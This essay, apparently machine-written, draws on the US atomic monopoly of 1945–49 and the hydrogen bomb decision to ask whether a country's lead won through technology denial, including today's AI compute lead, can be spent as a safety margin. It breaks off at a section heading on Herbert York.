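# Turning the Lead from Technology Denial into a Safety Margin: Cold War Cases and the AI Compute Lead

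## Technology denial, lead time and what a safety margin would be

Technology denial means keeping a rival from getting a technology. States do it through secrecy, export bans, control of scarce materials, and pressure on allies who might otherwise sell. The United States tried to keep the atomic bomb to itself after 1945. From 1949 to 1994 it belonged to CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, where it and its allies agreed on what not to sell to communist states. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the chips companies use to build artificial intelligence.

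The purpose of technology denial has been to keep a lead, meaning the time between one side reaching a capability and another reaching it. A country eight months ahead of its nearest rival in a powerful and poorly understood technology could use that lead in different ways. It could spend the eight months developing a stronger version, or produce as much of the current version as its factories allow. It could also stop for five months to find out how the technology fails, repair what it can, and still be first.

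Advocates of technology denial sometimes promise that the leader will use its lead to proceed carefully. We can check the historical record to see whether leaders have done so. The same three questions apply to every case, from the atomic bomb to AI chips: how far behind was the rival, how much of that gap did denial cause, and what did the leader do with the time?

### How denial works and how it fails

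The United States first tried to protect its nuclear lead through secrecy, but some of the people who built the bomb doubted from the start that this would work. In June 1945, a group of project scientists led by the physicist James Franck sent a report to the Secretary of War. *The Franck Report* (1945) argued that the basic facts of nuclear power were common knowledge and that Soviet scientists could retrace the American steps within a few years, however hard the United States tried to hide them. The scientists were just as doubtful about cornering the supply of uranium. Western powers controlled the largest known deposits, but the old Czechoslovak mines lay outside their reach, and the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the world's land, would very probably find ore of its own.

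For goods, the usual tool is the export licence. A government publishes a list of controlled items, and a company must get a licence to ship one. If officials refuse, the buyer turns to another supplier, so the leader also has to persuade other producing countries to refuse. CoCom existed for that purpose, though Galeev and Sastry point out in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that it was not based on a treaty.

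Officials also have to decide which parts of a technology to guard. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), written by a task force of industry executives and Pentagon officials, ranked seventeen ways of transferring technology between countries by how effective they were. Complete factories handed over ready to run came near the top, along with licences that included extensive teaching. Product sales and trade exhibits came near the bottom, because engineers who took a purchased product apart could rarely work out how to make it. The task force therefore wanted the government to guard design and manufacturing know-how above all, together with the few "keystone" machines that complete a production line, and to allow most products to be exported.

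Technology gets past all of these barriers. Spies steal documents, and the Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* (1985) cites press reports that a West German engineer gave the Soviet Union the complete plans of the Tornado fighter. Smugglers route goods through third countries, as they did with American VAX computers that went to South Africa and then through West Germany and Sweden to the Soviet Union. Allied firms sell controlled goods, as Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg did in the early 1980s. A National Academies panel concluded in *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* (1987) that controls slowed Soviet buyers and raised their costs, often to at least twice the market price, but seldom stopped them.

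The rival can also develop the technology itself, and a ban may give it a reason to try harder. In that case, denial could gain a few years but lead to a stronger competitor later.

### Why chips are the thing denied in AI

American AI policy controls a product, the chip, as well as the machines that make it. That looks like the opposite of the 1976 advice, and the reason is how developers build AI models.

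A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, a program processes huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, using chosen examples and rewards for good answers. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes chips. Compute is the general word for this computing power. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, and developing one from scratch already cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025.

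More compute has reliably produced better models. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) report that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010, increasing by a factor of about 350 million in thirteen years. They also explain why chips are easier to withhold than data or algorithms. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. Officials can count chips, and whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Very few firms make them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. Data and algorithms are very easy to copy. In the 1970s, the American government tried to restrict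 access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Sastry and colleagues compare chips to uranium, a scarce input that goes through an expensive and measurable process before it becomes useful or dangerous. The comparison fails once that process is complete, because a thief with a stolen bomb design still needs enriched uranium, whereas a thief who copies a trained model's weights skips the training and needs far fewer chips to run the model than to train it. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a partial form of such copying. In *2028* (2026), the American AI company Anthropic says Chinese models have stayed close to American ones because of distillation and loopholes in the chip rules, as well as Chinese talent.

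Two measures of the AI race therefore need separate names. The compute lead is the ratio between two countries' stocks of compute. The model gap is the number of months one side takes to match the other's best model. A given compute lead does not correspond to a fixed model gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

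### Lag, delay and usable lead

Those seven months are a lag, which measures how late the rival arrived. The lag doesn't measure how much of the delay denial caused, since the rival might have been late anyway, or how much time the leader can still use, which depends on how fast the rival moves from now on.

An invented example shows how far the numbers can differ. Country A builds a new kind of reactor in 1960 and forbids its export. Country B builds an equal one in 1970, so the lag is ten years. But B started late, had few trained engineers, and let its ministries quarrel over the budget. With free access to A's equipment it would have finished in 1968. The embargo caused two years of delay, and the other eight had nothing to do with it. Suppose A wanted to solve the reactor's safety problems before B caught up:

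| Time the safety work needs | Without the embargo (8 years) | With the embargo (10 years) | Contribution of the embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Enough time | Enough time | None |
| 9 years | Too little | Enough time | It makes the work possible |
| 12 years | Too little | Too little | None |

Denial changes the outcome only if the work takes more than eight years and no more than ten, so crediting the embargo with the whole decade overstates its effect fivefold.

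The historical record is similar, but the data are worse. A 1987 National Academies panel put the Western advantage over the Soviet Union at five to ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The panel could not tell how far controls had delayed Soviet weapons. Soviet documents that French intelligence obtained showed that buyers met only about a third of their requirements each year, which suggests some delay. But the Soviets caused part of that delay themselves. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, a military plant, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer.

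In March 1946, a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, made one of the few official estimates of how much lead time a secret protected. The committee, whose members included General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project, was sending the Secretary of State a plan by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. Negotiating over the plan would mean disclosing some atomic information. The committee estimated that this information might save as much as a year for a country that, working at full effort, could build atomic weapons in five years. It would save almost nothing for a country on a slower programme.

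The lag also depends on whether it is measured in the laboratory or in the field. The Heritage Foundation paper, which argued for tighter controls, claimed that the Soviet military turned a new technology into a fielded weapon in half the time the American military needed. If the Americans took eight years and the Soviets four, an American lead of four years in the laboratory would put both weapons in the field in the same year.

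The Defense Science Board task force called lead time "extremely perishable". The leader must find each improvement alone, while the follower adds its own improvements to whatever spreads from the leader, so the gap narrows with or without controls. The task force made an exception for revolutionary advances, which few people understand at first and a government can guard for longer. For ordinary progress, it recommended a continuing compromise in which the government withholds a technology until the rival is close to having it anyway.

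A usable lead can, however, be longer than the current lag. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) draws on two estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead in AI, but that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A follower may well slow down once it has nobody to imitate. The one-year figure is the relevant one for a government deciding how long it can wait, but it is a forecast.

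### What leaders spend a lead on

The most common argument for using lead time to build more capability is that the lead otherwise disappears. The 1987 panel of the National Academies said that the West's lead depended on continued Western progress. Anthropic makes a stronger claim about AI, that more compute allows more experiments, experiments yield better algorithms, and better models help to build their successors. If that is right, a leader that pauses loses more than the months of the pause, because it also gives up the compounding gains from that process.

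A leader can instead build more bombs, or more data centres to serve customers. The Franck group warned that a larger stockpile would not make the United States safe, because a rival afraid of falling hopelessly behind might be tempted to strike first.

The third use of a lead is diplomacy, where it loses value as it shrinks. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report (Barnard et al.) assumed that the American atomic monopoly could not last and that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. It concluded that the United States should trade the monopoly for international control while it still had one. Anthropic also expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the American advantage is large, and it wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that these policies would hold back, so it would benefit commercially from the policies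 its argument supports.

That leaves safety work, which means testing a technology, understanding it, securing it against theft and accident, and preparing society for its spread. In AI it includes alignment, or making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Sastry and colleagues think that control over compute may determine when others get a capability rather than whether they do, and that society should use the delay to prepare. In 1945 the Franck group similarly proposed that, if no international agreement came, the United States should use its head start to disperse its cities and industries so that no attack could cripple it.

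The phrase "good use of the time" can be ambiguous, as an argument by the same scientists shows. They considered delaying any demonstration of the bomb to postpone an arms race, but conceded that without a demonstration the public might not support further intensive development, and the time gained "will not be properly used". By proper use, they meant building more. A leader's actions during the time it gained are therefore better evidence than its description of them.

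### When a lead becomes a safety margin

A safety margin is time that a leader can spend testing, understanding or securing a technology before a rival takes the lead. A lead provides this margin only if three conditions hold.

The leader has to know roughly how long its lead will last. In June 1945 the Franck group estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw even. Nine months later the Acheson–Lilienthal estimate ranged from five to twenty years. A government cannot plan a careful programme around a range that wide, and if it fears the lower figure it will not slow down.

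The safety research also has to fit into the time the lead provides. Gan estimates this for a scenario in which the danger is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the year the rival needs to catch up allows 12 more, for a total of 30. To keep the monthly risk below a cap of around 1 percent, safety research must cut the danger of the final model by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings. With all of a company's compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task about 17. If safety research is half as productive, the task takes about 34 months and no longer fits. Gan took the inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. A regulator would therefore have to set the rules before knowing whether a one-year lead is enough or far too short.

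Finally, a lead can serve as a safety margin only if someone is able and willing to hold back. One government owned the American atomic bombs, but several companies build frontier AI models. If those companies are only weeks apart, none of them can use the country's months of lead over China to slow down without falling behind the others. They would need an agreement or an order to hold back together.

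A growing stock of compute makes the sacrifice smaller. In Gan's scenario a company's compute quadruples every year, so a company that starts a year late can follow the same development path with one eighth of its chips instead of half. The rest could go to safety research if the company's managers, or a government with authority over them, do not use those chips to speed up development.

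## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union exploded its first on 29 August 1949. American officials had tried to prolong their monopoly by keeping what they knew secret and buying up the uranium that any other country would need.

### The secret and the ore

Congress wrote the secrecy into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which moved the bomb programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (Restricted Data, 2013), a Senate committee added a new legal category to the bill, "restricted data", for information about atomic weapons and the materials in them. The House then required the FBI to investigate every employee with access to such data and raised the penalty for misuse or espionage to life imprisonment or death.

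The Act made no exception for allies. British scientists had helped to start the wartime project and had worked in its laboratories, but after 1946 American officials could no longer share the results with London. According to the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*, Britain also had no uranium reserve, because the two governments had agreed in July 1945 to give the United States all their jointly bought uranium until the war ended. The British built a bomb on their own and tested it in October 1952, three years after the Soviets.

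A bomb needs either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which a reactor produces from the rest. Both routes use a great deal of ore. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill founded the Combined Development Trust to buy it up, and General Groves became its chairman. Belgium, which ruled the Congo, agreed to sell the Trust ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide, according to State Department records. To hide such purchases from Congress, the Manhattan Project (the wartime bomb programme) moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* records Groves telling American, British and Canadian officials in December 1945 that the Trust was seeking "exclusive control" of all deposits worldwide.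 He hoped to finish mining the Congo's ore within ten years.

Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* puts the Trust's share of the world's known uranium at 97 percent. The figure goes back to a letter of 3 December 1945 to the Combined Policy Committee, which supervised the Trust. In it, Groves (1945) made the narrower claim that the Trust's countries controlled 97 percent of the output of existing producers. He also looked ten years ahead, to large, poor deposits that a country might develop if cost did not matter. The Trust's countries held 35 percent of those, and Russia and Argentina shared the rest. He thought Russian ore would probably stay in the ground "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". The economist Tyler Cowen, summarising a book by Gordin in Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), writes that 40 percent of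 the world's known reserves were inside the Soviet Union. The Trust had cornered the cheap ore, but this would not hold back a country willing to ignore the cost.

### What the forecasters expected

American policy after the war depended on how long the monopoly would last, and guesses ranged from two years to forever. Gordin has collected the best-known guesses, and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) collects those of the intelligence agencies.

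| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | 1952–1955 at a peacetime pace |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | About 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 1960–1965 if the work stayed completely secret |
| December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | About 1947 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | About 1951 |
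| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates (CIA) | 1950–1953 |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps 1970 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 |
| September 1948 | CIA | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Only Vandenberg predicted a Soviet bomb too early, and within six months he had changed his estimate to five years. Groves's estimate was the furthest off. On 28 November 1945 he told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that, with what he now knew, he could build a bomb again from nothing in about two years if nobody interfered. The next day he told the same committee that the Soviets would need fifteen to twenty years. In a magazine article of June 1948 he wrote that they would need at least a decade even if the Americans had sent them complete blueprints at the end of the war.

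The CIA's estimates of when the Soviet Union would first test an atomic bomb got worse with time. Its analysts began with a range of 1950 to 1953 and moved towards the later date as they refined their work. They issued the mid-1953 estimate again on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified papers on the episode, found that they repeated it on 20 September, after the test and three days before President Truman announced it.

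### Why the insiders did worse

Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a later Soviet bomb than people with less. Groves had the most access. Unlike most people who made public predictions, he knew that the Trust had cornered the rich ore. He also knew how much industry a bomb required, and he had asked the companies that supplied it what the Soviets could manage. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, quotes their answers from the records of May and June 1945. An official at DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford, said that even with the plans the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things". Union Carbide's vice president allowed at least ten years for a plant to separate uranium-235. DuPont's president, who assumed that the Soviets already had the basic plans, came closest, with an estimate of four or five years for a plutonium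 works.

All of this information was about how Americans had built the bomb. Houghton calls Groves's mistake mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will do a job in the same way and under the same limits. Szilard, Bethe and their colleagues knew less about the factories, but many of the project's scientists had met Soviet physicists between the wars and thought them quite capable of the work. Gordin gives them little credit for their closer estimate. The obstacles Groves worried about, above all the ore and the ruined industry, were the ones that delayed the Soviets, but he had not accounted for Stalin's ability to starve the rest of the economy to overcome them.

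The CIA had evidence that could have corrected the error but discounted it. In late 1946 a chemical engineer near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. By January 1947 the shipments had reached 30 tons a month, while the whole United States produced three to five tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was in turning uranium ore into metal. The analysts calculated that the Soviets could be making 60 tons of uranium metal a month, enough to suggest two large plutonium reactors. But prewar geological surveys indicated that the Soviet Union had too little ore for such a programme, so in June 1947 the analysts concluded that the Soviets probably had no more than a small pilot reactor. Steury attributes this choice partly to the analysts' background. Most were scientists, many of them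 from the Manhattan Project, and they trusted geological data more than an agent's report. The geological data were wrong, as the Soviets were already mining uranium in the Urals by 1946.

Secrecy also kept people from combining what they knew. Groves knew more than any other forecaster about Soviet spying on his project, but Gordin finds no sign that he allowed for it in his forecasts. As late as July 1950, CIA analysts held that spying had not helped the Soviets, although British police had arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs that February for passing them bomb secrets. Few forecasters said whether they meant a first test or a usable arsenal, so "five years" could remain the standard answer in 1945, 1947 and 1949.

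The pattern rests on about a dozen guesses, some from people with an interest in the answer. The Air Force, whose bombers would carry American atomic weapons, favoured an early date for the first Soviet bomb, while the Navy favoured a later one. Cowen calls the Air Force the one institution that got it right. Yet in July 1949 its intelligence directorate issued a multi-agency assessment that still gave mid-1953 as the probable date.

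### How much delay denial caused

Most of the Soviet lag came from the war and a slow start, not from American secrecy. In 1942, when the Americans were committing themselves to the bomb, the Germans were at Stalingrad. David Holloway, the historian of the Soviet project, describes its slow start in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). In October 1941 Moscow received a British report showing that a bomb was feasible, but did nothing with it, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap. As late as May 1945 the project's leaders were asking for only 400 more staff. Stalin made the bomb his first priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and his scientists tested one four years and nine days later, compared with about three and a half years for the Americans.

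Counting from that decree gives an upper limit on how long denial can have delayed the Soviet bomb. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, first promised a bomb in 1947, and Groves thought that his own team, starting over, could build one in two years. A Soviet project with plenty of rich ore and full access to American knowledge might therefore have finished around the end of 1947. The actual project finished some 20 months later. Part of that gap is due to war damage, Kurchatov's optimism, and a production reactor that, by Holloway's account, broke down and stood idle for a year.

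Denial slowed the Soviet bomb project most by limiting its uranium supply. Rich ore in Western hands was at least half uranium, while the Soviets worked with ore that was often only 1 or 2 percent uranium. In August 1945 they did not know where their supply would come from. Soviet scientists searching Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first experimental reactor. American troops had meanwhile removed about 1,000 tons from a part of Germany that was due to pass to the Soviets. If 100 tons saved a year at that stage, losing the other 1,000 must have slowed the project, though probably by no more than a year or so, because in 1946 the Soviets found large deposits in the mountains of their own German zone. Historians agree that the shortage caused a delay, but none cited here estimates its length in months, so a year is a rough guess.

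Espionage shortened the monopoly. Fuchs sent Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it, along with measurements on plutonium that the Soviets could not make because they had none. Their first bomb followed the design of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports that two historians had identified a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, seventy years after the event. Burr, citing Holloway's book, estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives Holloway's view more loosely, as months or even years. If secrecy had held, a delay of a year or two would have put the first Soviet test in 1950 or 1951, close to what Szilard, Bethe and Seitz, and the British had forecast without allowing for spies.

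Despite its espionage, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and mine uranium. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on its atomic project, about half of them prospecting for or mining uranium in the Soviet Union and eastern Europe. The Manhattan Project had employed 120,000 people directly at its peak. Prisoners did much of the Soviet labour, and the Kirkus review of Holloway's book mentions hundreds of thousands of them in the mines and elsewhere. Stalin told Kurchatov in January 1946 to spare no expense. Groves had expected the industrial work to take five years with a major effort and longer at a peacetime pace, but he did not believe that a country with some 26 million dead could make such an effort.

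Denial therefore accounted for perhaps one year of the four-year Soviet lag, and nearly all of that year came from denying the Soviets uranium ore. Without denial, they would still have trailed by about three years because the Americans had started earlier.

### Bargaining with the monopoly

American diplomats were the first to use the time the monopoly gave the United States. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan of March 1946 proposed giving up the monopoly in exchange for international control. It would have created an Atomic Development Authority to own the mines, plants and materials from which anyone could make a bomb. The plan left out punishments to avoid suggesting distrust of Moscow. Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American proposal at the United Nations. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch kept the Authority and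 added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council. The Americans would destroy their own bombs last, once the Authority could ensure that nobody else could build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

Five days after Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which all countries would ban the bomb before discussing inspection. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm with no means of checking on the Soviets. Neither government changed its position in the next six months. On 31 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from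 going further.

Moscow had reasons to oppose the plan besides its sequence. Papers from Stalin's archive, which Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, treated the plan as a device to preserve the American monopoly. Stalin wanted his own bomb, and until he had it he wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from theirs. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project. If so, a softer American offer would have changed little. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that he began his book believing, as the physicist Niels Bohr had, that early openness might have prevented the arms race, but no longer believed it by the end. He still thinks Truman should have spoken plainly to Stalin about the bomb at Potsdam in July 1945, because silence poisoned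 relations for no benefit. In the ten months between Hiroshima and Baruch's speech, the two governments discussed creating a UN commission but nothing of substance about the bomb.

### Bombs and war plans

The official count of American bombs stayed secret until 1993. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* reproduces an older series with higher counts, and both series still circulate.

| Year | Stockpile, Department of Energy (1993) | Built that year | Stockpile, Gartner |
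|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 235 |

Even the lower stockpile figures overstate how many usable bombs the United States had in the early years. According to a history in the document archive of ICAAD, an advocacy group, the stockpile in early 1947 probably consisted of parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. The slow pace was not deliberate. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that he was losing key people every day because Congress had not settled the programme's future, and that Los Alamos had nowhere to house the staff it needed.

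By the official count, the United States built 179 atomic bombs in these five years, 166 of them in 1948 and 1949, when the CIA still expected the monopoly to last until about 1953. Tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948 proved designs that got more explosive power from the same scarce material. Norris, Cochran and Arkin record that factories began turning out the first mass-produced bomb in March 1949, and that Los Alamos had started work in May 1948 on a bomb light enough for battlefield use. The war plans grew faster than the arsenal. The Joint Chiefs' emergency plan of December 1948, Trojan, called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities, when the official stockpile was fifty.

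### Whether any of it went to safety

In April 1945 Groves promised the Secretary of War that the country's future would be "much safer" if it continued to lead in atomic weapons (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, 1945). On that view, the lead itself provided safety, so there was no reason to give up any of it for another purpose. Chester Barnard, who helped write the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, later called the belief in security through technical superiority "a most deadly illusion" (Norris, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, 2013).

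Some of the work concerned the dangers of the weapon. The army sent doctors to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, first to make sure that American troops could enter safely. Groves reported from their findings that the bombs had left no lasting radioactivity, and he told the senators that his doctors considered death from radiation "a very pleasant way to die". He also warned them that a bomb exploding near the ground would contaminate the area for months. Congress put civilians in charge of the weapons, which was a safeguard of a kind, but it could have done so without a lead over the Soviets. The Franck group had urged dispersing the cities in 1945, but nobody did so.

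The clearest example of the United States using the time well was its system for detecting foreign tests. In September 1947 General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, ordered the air force to build one, and Burr describes an interim network that was working routinely by the spring of 1949. On 3 September 1949, filters on a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust. The system had produced 111 earlier alerts, all caused by natural events such as earthquakes. If Kurchatov had met his first deadline, the Soviet bomb would have gone off before the network existed, and the Americans might not have known that their monopoly was over.

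A government that wanted to use the monopoly for careful work would have needed a deadline. In June 1947 the CIA's analysts gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb, assuming the worst case, in which the Soviets kept pace with the wartime American project from then on. The Soviets tested a bomb four months before that date, in August 1949. Work begun in June 1947 with a deadline of January 1950 would have been almost done by then, while work planned around the probable date of mid-1953 would have been little more than a third done. The earliest plausible date was therefore a usable deadline, even though the forecast as a whole was bad. Officials seem to have remembered it only after the test. In October 1949 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that his agency had been wrong by only "a few months". The chairman, Senator Brien McMahon,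 responded by reading him the estimate of mid-1953.

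## The decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1952

On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced the Soviet atomic test. The American monopoly was over, but the United States would have about 170 bombs by the end of the year. Over the next four months a small group of officials and scientists argued in secret about whether to respond by building a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. The government's senior scientific advisers advised against building it, arguing that the American lead in atomic bombs made it safe to hold back.

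### Fission and fusion

An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. A neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei until the bomb blows itself apart. Designers cannot enlarge the bomb indefinitely, because too much uranium or plutonium in one place starts the chain reaction early.

A hydrogen bomb also uses fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Its fuel is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in ordinary water. Deuterium cost cents per gram in the 1940s, while uranium-235 and plutonium cost hundreds of dollars. The nuclei fuse only at hundreds of millions of degrees, so designers planned to ignite the fuel with an atomic bomb. A bigger explosion would then need only more deuterium. Both sides in the debate called the weapon the Super.

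*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces the idea of a hydrogen bomb to a lunch in early 1942, when the physicists Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi discussed it. Teller's first rough equations suggested that the bomb might ignite the light elements in the earth's crust, but better calculations that summer ruled this out. By 1944 the Los Alamos laboratory had found that deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, would probably lose heat too fast to burn. Tritium, a still heavier form, would make the fuel easier to light, but it had to be made in reactors. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) calculates that the neutrons needed to make one kilogram of tritium could instead make about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs.

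Los Alamos was also working on a more modest use of fusion. In a "booster", a little deuterium and tritium inside an atomic bomb produces extra neutrons, which make the fission more efficient.

### The advisers' proposal

On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to make an intensive effort on the Super. At his request they referred the question to the Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Eight of the nine advisers met in Washington on 29 and 30 October.

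The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and that many tests might be necessary. A Super would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an existing atomic bomb but destroy only 20 to 100 times the area, because the area a blast destroys grows as roughly the two-thirds power of its energy. The 170 American bombs could therefore destroy about as much area as two to nine Supers.

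No member endorsed a high-priority programme, but they disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the weapon. Six, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build it. They thought the Super might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light", and wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought the United States could very probably detect another country's preparations once these led to a test, even without inspectors.

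Both groups thought restraint was safe because the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs if the Soviets built a Super and used it. The majority expected those bombs to be "comparably effective". It also argued that an American Super would not deter the Soviets from making their own. The majority thought it far from certain that the Soviets would have one within a decade, but the Soviets built one in six years.

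The committee wanted to hold back on this weapon only. Its report also recommended studying how to produce more uranium-235 and plutonium, intensifying work on battlefield weapons, and pressing ahead with the booster if tests in 1951 went well. The advisers had been less consistent than their language suggests. Galison and Bernstein show that Oppenheimer and Fermi favoured the Super during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, and supported work on it again from 1947. On 21 October 1949, a week before the meeting, Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon".

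### The case for going ahead

The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949) records a three-to-two split among the commissioners. The chairman, David Lilienthal, and two colleagues advised Truman against the weapon. They had military as well as moral grounds, since the whole Commission accepted that Supers might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956, compared with making more atomic bombs. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly first and go ahead with the bomb if that failed. Dean wrote that publicly promising not to build it would hand the Soviets a potential monopoly, shake western Europe's confidence and have no good effect on the Kremlin.

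Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, made the fullest case for building the hydrogen bomb. He wrote that the United States must be as well armed as any possible enemy and had never accepted less. He estimated that development would take about two years, so a Soviet programme that had started early might already be nearly finished. He did not expect "a government of atheists" to give up a weapon on moral grounds, or the Kremlin to believe an American promise. The advisers had objected to the bomb as a weapon of mass destruction, but Strauss pointed out that some of them had recommended work on it in June 1945.

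The commissioners also disagreed about whether a refusal could be undone. Henry Smyth, who voted with Lilienthal, thought a refusal was easier to reverse than an approval, so the president could say no and review the question soon. Strauss thought reversing a public refusal during a crisis might look like a declaration of hostile intent, in which case restraint would become riskier the longer it lasted.

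The weeks of argument did settle one safety question, which was how many Supers it would take to pollute the atmosphere dangerously. On 9 November the Commission told Truman that as few as ten might do so, and that it hoped to have a tentative answer shortly. By 25 November Strauss could report that new studies put the number at many hundreds.

Other supporters were more reluctant. The chemist Harold Urey said he was very unhappy to conclude that the United States should build the bomb, but that it should not "intentionally lose the armaments race". In *The Advisors* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), Michael Krepon calls this the clinching argument.

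### Truman's decision

Truman appointed a committee of three to advise him: Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. McGeorge Bundy, who later became President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed what followed in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The committee met only twice. Acheson spoke to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not understand why they thought American restraint would lead the Soviets to hold back, and Bundy finds that neither man ever gave a solid reason. Meanwhile the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent Truman a paper through Johnson. They argued that a Soviet Super without an American one would be "intolerable" and that American restraint would not stop the Soviets from building one, though they did not ask for a crash programme. By 19 January Truman had decided that the Chiefs' position made good sense.

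On 31 January 1950 the three men brought Truman a two-page recommendation to go ahead. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, and they all nodded. "In that case," Truman said, "we have no choice." The meeting took seven minutes. Six weeks later, after Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

### Herbert York's alternative worlds

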